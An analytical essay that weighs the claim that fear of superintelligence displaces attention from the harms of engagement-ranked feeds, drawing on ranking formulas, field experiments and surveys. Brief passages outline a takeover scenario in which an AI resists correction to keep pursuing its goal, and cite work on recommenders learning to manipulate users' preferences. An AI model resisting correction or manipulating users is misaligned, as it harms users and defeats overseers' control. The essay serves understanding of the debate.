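# Fear of future AI and attention to the harms of existing digital platforms

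## What the argument says and where it came from

Many people fear that AI systems more capable than humans will one day escape human control and cause enormous damage, perhaps even human extinction. Some critics reply that this fear is misdirected. Social networks, video sites and other platforms (online services that choose what each user sees) already use algorithms to steer behaviour on a very large scale. The critics argue that the fear of future AI comes partly from people's experience of these platforms, but that people direct it at an imagined machine while giving the platforms less scrutiny than they should.

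Suppose a 25-year-old woman spends her evenings on a video app. The app's recommender system, the software that ranks clips for each user, records that she finishes videos about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. It puts more of these videos at the top of her feed, and by midnight she has seen forty. At two she is still awake, thinking about a machine that models people closely, finds out what moves them, and increases a single number regardless of what happens to anyone. A critic would tell her that this description already fits the app's recommender system.

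It's a good line, but it packs several claims into one.

### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Existing platforms already do, in kind, what people fear future AI will do.
2. The people who fear future AI most are among the people whom platforms affect most.
3. Part of their fear has moved from the platforms, which caused it, to future AI.
4. Attention to future AI comes at the expense of attention to present harms.

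Conclusion: attention should move from future AI to the present.

In the opening premise, "in kind" means that a video feed is the same sort of thing as the feared machine, because both are software that pursues a measurable target at the cost of what people care about. It does not mean that a feed has come close to killing everyone. On most platforms the target is engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that the company can count. Psychologists call the movement of fear in premise 3 displacement, and the stock example is the employee who is furious with the boss and shouts at the children. "Present harms" covers the damage that existing systems already do, such as compulsive use, misinformation, bias and surveillance. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that existential risk, in particular, draws attention away from those harms.

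The premises don't follow from one another, though they sound as if they do. Even if platforms manipulate their users much as a future AI might, the woman with the phone could still be an unusual case. The people most afraid of future AI might be researchers who read technical papers all day and have no social media accounts.

If heavy users do turn out to fear AI more than other people, displacement is only one possible explanation. Their feeds may have shown them more about AI, some of it accurate, in which case they picked up the fear from the platform without displacing anything. An anxious temperament could also lead someone both to scroll late at night and to worry about AI, with neither habit causing the other.

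Suppose her fear is displaced. The hours she spent reading about superintelligence may still have come out of the time she used to give to football. They may even have led her to read about recommender systems, which she had never heard of before. A sober fear with no hidden cause can also draw attention away from other concerns, just as well as a displaced one. A foundation officer with one grant to award faces that trade-off whatever anyone's unconscious motives are.

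The conclusion doesn't follow even from all four premises together. Shifting attention to present harms is worthwhile only if it does more good there, which depends on how likely and how bad the future danger is, and on how much anyone can do about it. If the danger is large and close, focusing on it may be justified even if neglecting present harms does real damage. Critics therefore need another premise to reach the conclusion, usually that the danger is far-fetched or that present harms are easier to fix.

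None of the four premises settles whether advanced AI is dangerous, either. A man may check the gas taps every night because his marriage is failing, and the gas may still be leaking. The claim about existing platforms can even support the fear, because if companies can't get fairly simple ranking software to serve its users, that seems like a reason to worry about much more powerful software. So why the woman is afraid, what her fear takes away from other causes, and whether she is right are separate questions, and evidence about one is little help in answering the others.

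### Existential risk and the two communities

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers such as Toby Ord use this broad definition, but that people who argue about AI mostly mean extinction.

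They sort the AI scenarios into two pathways. In the first, people use AI to cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, such as by designing a pathogen. In the second, which gets more attention in the literature, the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The argument for the second begins with the difficulty designers have in specifying exactly what they want, like King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. If AI systems become able to improve themselves, their abilities may quickly surpass people's. By the time the designers notice the mistake and try to correct it, the system has both a reason and the ability to resist.

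The comparison with platforms draws mainly on the first step of this reasoning. A feed that ranks by engagement is a fair example of a system built around a target that nobody quite wanted. The comparison is much less useful for explaining fears of misuse. It's hard to see how scrolling through a feed would by itself explain a fear of home-made viruses, so even a fully successful version of the argument would account for only part of what people are afraid of.

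Two groups do most of the arguing. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and writers concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Well-known members include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with harms from AI already in use, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and bad working conditions. Many of its academics meet at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

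The division between AI safety and AI ethics is partly a matter of habit. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the obvious definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, work on bias, privacy and misinformation is AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that people in the field often treat such work as marginal or as something else entirely, because they think of their subject as catastrophe from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider this a mistake and want the two groups to work together, partly because the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert when governments ask for advice. Misinformation and damage to the democratic process, two of the usual complaints about platforms, are classed as ethics. These labels are rough, since some people work on both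 sets of problems and some of the ethics community's worries, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, are also about the future.

### How the argument took shape

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and found many readers in the technology industry. In October 2016 the tech entrepreneur Maciej Cegłowski answered it with a talk, also called *Superintelligence*, that already contains much of the later criticism. Cegłowski gave reasons to doubt that the scenario could happen, then turned to what he called the outside argument, which concerns what believing in the scenario does to people. He compared the believers to nine-year-olds in a tent who shine flashlights and mistake their own shadows on the canvas for a monster. Psychologists call this projection, which means seeing one's own traits or conduct in someone or something else. Cegłowski ended by saying that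 the industry had built a powerful system of social control and that the people running it were "distracted by a crazy idea".

The frightened children he describes are the people who build and run the platforms, though, and the woman with the phone is one of their customers. Programmers who see their own ambitions in an imaginary machine are projecting, while a user whose unease about her feed turns into unease about superintelligence is displacing it. Evidence of projection would not be evidence of displacement, but later versions of the argument switch between the two.

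One of Cegłowski's complaints is now dated. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of the time. By 2025, Harding and Kirk-Giannini were describing a field with a large experimental side, in which researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, attack them to find weaknesses and study their internal computations.

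In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) accused the tech industry's capitalists of projection. In 2018 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, published the essay "What worries me about AI". According to *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, a large part of his worry was how much social media companies know about their users. His essay moved the discussion closer to the claim that the feared machine already exists.

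Public anxiety may have moved in the opposite direction from the one the argument describes. *Welcoming Our New Robot Overlords*, a 2021 essay in The New Atlantis, recalls that scientists and executives had been predicting a machine revolt only a few years earlier. It argues that this fear faded after the 2016 American election and that people came to fear social media and the mobs that gather there. They even looked to automated moderation to protect them from one another. The essay concedes that one fear may partly have turned into the other, since people also blamed algorithms for online hatred. This is a critic's reading of the public mood, with no survey to support it. But if fear can shift from imagined machines to real platforms, people who make the argument need to explain why it would now shift in the other direction.

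In 2022 the argument appeared inside the AI safety community. On LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early writing on AI risk, one contributor wrote that an AI takeoff was already under way and running on human minds. Later that year the same person told readers that their terror of AI was really an inner pain they were avoiding. The post attributed this pain more to old emotional wounds than to social media feeds, and it said explicitly that AI risk might be real.

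When the argument reached a wide public in 2023, it no longer included most of the psychology. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a short statement on extinction risk, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and many academics. Objections followed within days. In June Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was diverting attention that regulators should have given to other problems. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained the same month that a "sci-fi narrative" drew people away from work they could start immediately. In October Joy Buolamwini,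 the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

The journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial that June. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial made two complaints about talk of doomsday: it feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which suits the technology companies, and it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. (They also recast the distraction argument in formal terms.)

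Some of the people who made the complaint in 2023 had no objection to platforms. In June, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate a waste of the public's attention. In November, Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, warned that speculative predictions might crowd out "proximate challenges". So a person can believe that fear of future AI is a distraction without accepting the rest of the argument. The critics of 2023 also usually offered no data. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors came closest to explaining how the distraction would work. They pointed out in the magazine *Noema* that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That's true, but it doesn't show which topic loses attention when AI risk gains it.

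The restatements of 2025 and 2026 put more emphasis on who profits. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to both the hopeful and the fearful pictures of superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but were nothing like a separate species. That December, O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accused the industry's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who could make it safe. The following June, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk to a new audience.

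On 9 September 2026, several employees of Anthropic wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) replied the next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build such a machine. His claim is a forecast about technology and needs its own evidence, but it would support shifting attention to existing harms without any theory of why people are afraid. Two more replies appeared on 14 September. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption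 leaves out data centres and military AI, while executives get rich.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) followed ten days later and focused on war and health care, where inflated claims about AI had encouraged people to use it before it was ready. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had just received a Right Livelihood Award, called the talk of existential risk a cover for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. These critics want attention for present harms, but their examples are data centres, weapons and hospitals rather than video feeds. Even if the public took their advice, platforms might get little of the attention.

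Fast Company Middle East's *The real AI threat is algorithms that ‘enrage to engage’* presents a version of the argument centred on platforms. It treats executives' warnings of an AI apocalypse as a smokescreen for feed algorithms that change how people behave, increasingly towards violence. But a smokescreen is deliberate, whereas displacement happens to the frightened person without their noticing. A critic who claims that executives spread the fear to protect their business needs evidence about executives, and that evidence wouldn't explain why the woman with the phone can't sleep.

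## Whether today's platforms already resemble the AI people fear

The argument's first premise was that existing platforms already do the same kinds of things people fear future AI will do. To judge that, it helps to know what happens after someone opens an app and before the posts appear.

### How ranking works

Most large platforms go about it in roughly the same way. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, a few months before it became X. Arvind Narayanan went through the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard system for predicting engagement. X (2026) has since rebuilt most of the machinery, but the basic procedure is the same:

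1. Software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, linger on it, block its author and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.
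4. The system sorts the posts by score and shows the ones at the top.

As a formula, score = Σ (weight × probability), with one term for each action.

In another example, the woman with the phone could see either of two posts at the top of her feed. One is a friend's photographs of a new allotment, and the other is a stranger's rant that people under thirty are too lazy to work. All the numbers below, including the weights, are invented.

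| Action | Weight (invented) | Friend's photographs | Stranger's rant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| Reply | 12 | 2% | 10% |
| Click "not interested" | −20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.52** | **0.81** |

The photographs score (1 × 0.30) + (12 × 0.02) − (20 × 0.001) = 0.52. The rant scores (1 × 0.01) + (12 × 0.10) − (20 × 0.02) = 0.81, so it goes first, even though she would much rather see the allotment. She is five times as likely to reply to the rant, as the model predicts, because she wants to tell the stranger he's wrong. The problem is that the formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight. If that weight were 5 instead of 12, the photographs would go first, scoring 0.38 to the rant's 0.11.

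In August 2026, X published the actual weights it uses to rank posts. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who already have, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance of one needs a very large weight to affect the score. The system also makes about sixty predictions per post and then adjusts the total, for example by cutting the score of posts from strangers by a quarter.

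An outsider can't tell from the formula how it affects anyone's feed. As Narayanan pointed out, the patterns that matter are in the trained models, which Twitter couldn't release without exposing users' data. To find out what the ranking favours, researchers have to collect real feeds and ask the users about them.

### What the ranking favours

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed for 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They shuffled the two lists together and asked how angry the author of each tweet seemed, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted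 to see more like it.

The differences here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary from one tweet to the next. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets (0.47). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 each), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

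Overall, readers wanted the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06, so Twitter wasn't mainly showing people things they disliked. But they wanted the ranking's political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets shown to each person by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This complicates the idea that platforms should aim for stated preference instead of engagement, because what people say they want is not necessarily good for them or for anyone else.

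Later work on X compared feeds with users' broader values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set up feeds according to values they chose, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement-based order. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and examined their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, but the posts that the ranking pushed upwards tended to clash with them.

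Replies seem to be the reason X's algorithm promoted ragebait. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the ranking appeared to learn a lot from those replies. The study didn't test this by changing the weights, so the explanation was an inference. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, later largely confirmed it, writing that the reply predictor had been the biggest source of ragebait. Bier added that X had recently given replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which by Bier's own figure cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (On JOPR's reading of the code, the change adds 15 to a weight of 5, so the boost is fourfold.) If changing one weight made a large difference, the ranking was not very hard to correct once someone at the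 company decided to do so.

Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, argued in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms should learn from people's values as well as their engagement. Epstein added that a feed built on values could repeat the user's tastes. Milli and colleagues' re-sorted timelines suggest this warning is fair.

### What the ranking does to people

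The frightening claim about platforms is that they change people. Testing it requires an experiment, because a feed full of angry posts could leave its readers largely unchanged.

The first large experiments that changed people's feeds found no detectable effect on how users felt about the opposing party. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, hid reshared posts from others, and showed others less content from sources that shared their politics.

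In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install an extension that re-sorted their feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. About a tenth of the average feed qualified. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others' feeds for a week.

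Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterwards, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare changes of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Anger and sadness, measured by questions inside the feed, also changed by roughly four to five points out of 100. A survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions, so those effects probably faded fast. Time on the site and rates of liking and sharing didn't change measurably.

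The study appeared in *Science* in 2025, and a much larger one followed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The test ran for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts with qualities like curiosity and compassion, a second also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from credible outlets. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Taken together, the five rankings lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

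That effect is small, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't change. They spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. So the ranking that is better for society isn't always worse for business, which weakens the view that financial incentives make change impossible.

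An experiment on X helps to explain the early failures. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Among those who already had the ranked feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

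The ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore miss an effect it had years earlier. This makes the Meta results less reassuring. But Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on party loyalty, hostility between parties or well-being, in either direction.

In these experiments, ranking changes people somewhat, mostly by a few points on a survey scale. The true effect on a society could be larger. When a platform changes its ranking for everybody, politicians and journalists learn what does well and write accordingly, and an experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't detect that. Stray and colleagues also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most scrolling happens, so they couldn't reach users like the woman with her video app at two in the morning.

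### The case that it has already begun

Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing people until they are easier to predict than by showing them what they already like. For example, a man with a mild interest in politics might click on anything, but once he is convinced that the other party is evil, he will reliably click on stories that agree. In the passage, quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, Russell grants that such algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but points out that they influence billions of people. In his BBC Reith Lectures, as Computing's *Social media* reported, he said that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

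If that's true, today's platforms closely resemble the AI people fear. A machine with a simple target would have learned to reach it by changing people, though nobody programmed it to do that.

The argument applies only to a system whose target includes the man's clicks next month, so that changing him can be worth losing a few clicks today. The formula that X describes scores each post by his likely response to that post, and it has no term for how he might change over the following months. Such a system can still change him as a side effect, without having learned to do so for the sake of later clicks. For example, X's model predicts whether a user will follow a post's author, and Gauthier and colleagues found that following has lasting effects.

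A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers in the AI safety community, asked *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Some evidence comes from a Berkeley study by Russell, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and others. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, certain recommender systems in the study tried to manipulate users' preferences and moods. The users were simulated, so the study shows that the mechanism can work but not whether any company's feed uses it. The experiment on X was closer to real life, but its results only partly fit Russell's account. Opinions shifted in one political direction rather than towards both extremes, and Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became more predictable.

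One participant in the forum discussion suggested a cleaner test: checking whether training would still produce a recommender that serves extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. If so, Russell's explanation is wrong, and recommenders serve extreme posts because they get more clicks. Only someone with access to a platform's models could run that test properly.

David Chapman's online book *Better without AI* (2023) argues that people should fear power rather than intelligence, and that recommender systems already have a lot of power. This argument doesn't require the algorithm to have learned anything clever. In pursuit of advertising money, recommender systems inflame political conflict and weaken the institutions that societies rely on. On this view, the apocalypse is already under way, and people waiting for a machine with a mind of its own are overlooking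 it.

This version is harder to refute than Russell's because it gives so little detail about mechanism. But it does claim that the harm is apocalyptic in scale, and the experiments give that only modest support, with effects of a few degrees on a feeling thermometer. Chapman could fairly reply that nobody has run the relevant experiment, in which a whole country gives up ranked feeds for ten years.

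In March 2023 the technology critic Tristan Harris, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that social media had been humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity had lost. They said that very primitive software, which only chose what people saw, had been enough to damage mental health and democracy, and that language models were the second contact. The field experiments cannot establish a claim as strong as "lost." Harris, Harari and Raskin used the comparison to argue that companies should slow down with more powerful AI, while Cegłowski and the critics who followed him treat the same resemblance as a reason to think less about future machines.

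The 2022 LessWrong post took the idea furthest, claiming that an AI takeoff was already running on human minds. Its central term is "egregore", an occult word for a being that arises from a group of people. The post uses it for a pattern of ideas, such as communism or QAnon, that is carried by a group and behaves as if it had aims of its own. The author sees egregores as living things that compete for money, votes and attention, and believes the internet has sped up their evolution.

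The author's example is American tax filing, which the government could make almost effortless but doesn't, largely because companies that sell tax software lobby against it. Firing the chief executive of such a company would change nothing, since the next one would have to do the same to keep the job. On this account, the company pursues its aim through whoever is in charge. The author thinks that many such patterns benefit from people being a little stunned and easy to programme, and that stunned people can't think clearly about AI or much else. Researchers trying to align a future machine are therefore, in the author's view, fixated on the moment when humanity loses the last of its control, even though it is already losing control. The author's remedy starts with people noticing which ideas they are serving.

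This version bears less directly on the premise than the other three, because an egregore is made of people and slogans. Recommender systems help it spread, but the post's argument would apply just as well to a religious war in 1620, and most of it would still hold if every feed were chronological.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is strongest on the problem of targets. On feeds that serve billions of people, researchers have measured differences between what users engage with and what they want. The example of the allotment and the rant illustrates how a machine could do exactly what its formula rewards and still make people miserable.

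The usual fear about advanced AI is that its designers won't get what they want, whereas a platform's designers often do get the engagement they want, while users lose out. That looks more like an ordinary conflict of interest between a business and its customers, like the one tobacco companies had long before neural networks existed. The ragebait on X was perhaps closer to the feared case, since by Bier's account the company knew about a side effect of its own formula and eventually took successful steps to reduce it.

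The comparison is much weaker on planning. X's model scores each candidate post without access to the others, so that the score doesn't depend on which posts are in the same batch. Such a system can have terrible effects, but it can't carry out a strategy that takes months and depends on nobody noticing.

The ranking system also does nothing to keep itself running. Meta turned off ranking for experimental groups on Facebook and Instagram, and X let its users turn it off with a tab. The resistance comes from the company, whose revenue depends on the feed. The LessWrong author would reply that the company and the feed together form the creature. That's reasonable, but then the thing that resembles the feared AI is a corporation, and people have centuries of experience with corporations. Governments tax them, fine them and occasionally break them up. This isn't easy, as the tax software shows,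 but it doesn't require outwitting something far cleverer than every human being.

Platforms have contributed to killing. In 2018 the head of a United Nations inquiry said that social media had played a determining role in Myanmar, where the army was driving out the Rohingya minority. But people did the killing, and nobody has described a plausible way for a ranked feed to kill everyone. The collapse of institutions that Chapman describes would be an existential catastrophe only if there were never any recovery, and the evidence so far is weak support for that.

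### Whether a better culture would make AI safer

Readers who replied to the LessWrong post objected that even if the post is right about egregores, it isn't clear that taming them would do anything about AI. One commenter pointed out that no popular movement wants the world full of paperclips (the stock example of a pointless goal that an AI might pursue). If a future system ends up with a strange goal, the cause will be something in its training, and a saner public won't change that. Another argued that getting an AI to serve anyone at all has to come before the question of whom it serves.

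The author agreed that a future AI's goals would probably have little to do with those of present-day movements and companies, but answered that what matters is whether those groups build it. They are no better than anyone else at making an AI that does what they want. But they are very prone to making an AI by accident, and being as surprised as everybody else by the result, because each is chasing money or advantage and none can think far ahead.

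It's a good answer, and it changes the claim. The post's original claim was that the takeover people fear is already happening. The claim in the reply is that what is happening now will cause that takeover, which could be true even if the two had nothing in common.

Several commenters also doubted the remedy. One noted that the people who had contributed most to AI safety had done so by working on concrete questions, with no sign that they had first purified their minds. A reply suggested that those people were already unusually free of the influences in question, which is possible but hard to check. Another commenter compared the plan with the scientific revolution. Early scientists wanted to know how objects fall, and they developed better habits of thought by trying to find out, without having set out to free themselves from society's bad ideas. The commenter thought that movements whose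 main goal was to free the mind had nearly always ended up controlled by something worse. Another objection was that time is short. Some technical problems may take many years to solve however clear-headed everyone becomes, so somebody has to work on them in the meantime.

If the author's answer is right, the part of present-day culture that matters most for future AI is the competition between the companies building it. Changing the weight on replies would do very little about that competition. Someone persuaded by the answer also has no reason to be less afraid of future AI, since, on this view, the people now in a position to build such a system are the least able to stop.

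## Whether the people who fear AI most are the most affected by platforms

The argument's second premise was that the people who fear future AI most are among those whom platforms affect most. The woman who watches forty videos about superintelligence in an evening fits this premise, but she is a made-up example. A direct test would measure how much platforms affect each person in a large group, ask everyone in it about existential risk from AI, and compare the two. No published study appears to have done this. Several studies come fairly close, and more of their results go against the premise than support it.

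### What "fear" and "affected" can mean

Which people fear AI most depends on what "fear" means. An actuary might put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10% and sleep well, while her brother puts it at 1% and lies awake. She is more afraid if fear means a probability estimate, but he is if it means anxiety. Opinion polls usually measure stated concern, which is different again, since people can tell a pollster they are concerned about something they rarely think about.

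*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard, asking separately how large the risk is, how confident people were in their answers, and how much priority reducing the risk should have.

Studies of "AI anxiety" tend to be much broader. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, defines it as fear, anxiety and stress that come from too little understanding of AI's effects or too little control over them. This definition covers both a nurse who can't work the new software and a researcher who expects extinction. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) gave 1,151 adults a 63-item questionnaire. Six items were about losing jobs, and only three were about AI systems acting on their own or dominating people. Someone could score high on most of the questionnaire without having thought about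 superintelligence.

"Affected" is just as loose, since it could mean hours of use, use beyond what a person wants, or a change in mood or beliefs. A man who sells furniture on Instagram may be content to spend six hours a day there, while a student who spends forty minutes wishes it were none. Beliefs can also change without any detectable change in mood, as they did in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues.

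The premise has twelve versions, because one word has three meanings and the other has four. A study that tests one version is weak evidence about the others.

### How much platforms affect their users

The best measurements of unwanted use come from an experiment that three economists ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Each participant installed an Android app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the economists together call social media. They looked for the two things economists mean by addiction. One is habit formation, in which using something today makes a person use more of it later. The other is a self-control problem, in which a person plans to cut down and then doesn't.

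To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their usual use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the following day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's average phone use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. It's hard to see why they would pay to limit their own phone use unless they expected to need the help.

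Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. If the people who fear AI most are also the most affected by platforms, that 13% should include an unusually high share of people who are afraid of AI, but the published results don't include participants' views on AI.

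*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the journal article on the same experiment, adds that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Surveys that ask people whether their use is out of control will therefore miss some of those affected. The figures are also from 2020, before short videos had spread to nearly every platform, and today's feeds may be harder to stop using.

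The effects on mood are much smaller. Before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Staying off for the longer period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to the 52.4th.

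Anxiety, the part of the index most relevant here, improved least. The changes were 0.028 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.024 for Instagram, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Heavy users did not clearly benefit more than light users. These results fit poorly with the idea that platforms make people generally anxious and that fear of AI is one result.

The experiment has a large limitation, though, because it mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. People who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all their apps combined, and people who gave up Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps. Leaving every feed at once might make a bigger difference. Averages can also hide effects on vulnerable groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, although the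 researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

An earlier experiment found somewhat larger effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, including small improvements in anxiety. Their political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations and their knowledge of the news by 0.19. Facebook seems to have affected what people knew and believed more than how they felt.

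Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect on well-being as many earlier researchers had, by comparing heavy Facebook users with lighter ones. This made Facebook look far more harmful than the experiment did. In the 2020 data, the same kind of comparison gave errors in unpredictable directions. The available studies of platform use and fear of AI all compare people this way, so even a strong correlation would be poor evidence that platforms cause the fear.

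### What surveys have found

The largest body of evidence is about internet use in general. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

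In many of these countries, concern about AI was less common among people who were online almost constantly. The gap was especially large in Greece, where 20% of near-constant users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who went online less often. If the people who fear AI most were also the most affected by platforms, near-constant users would probably be the more concerned group.

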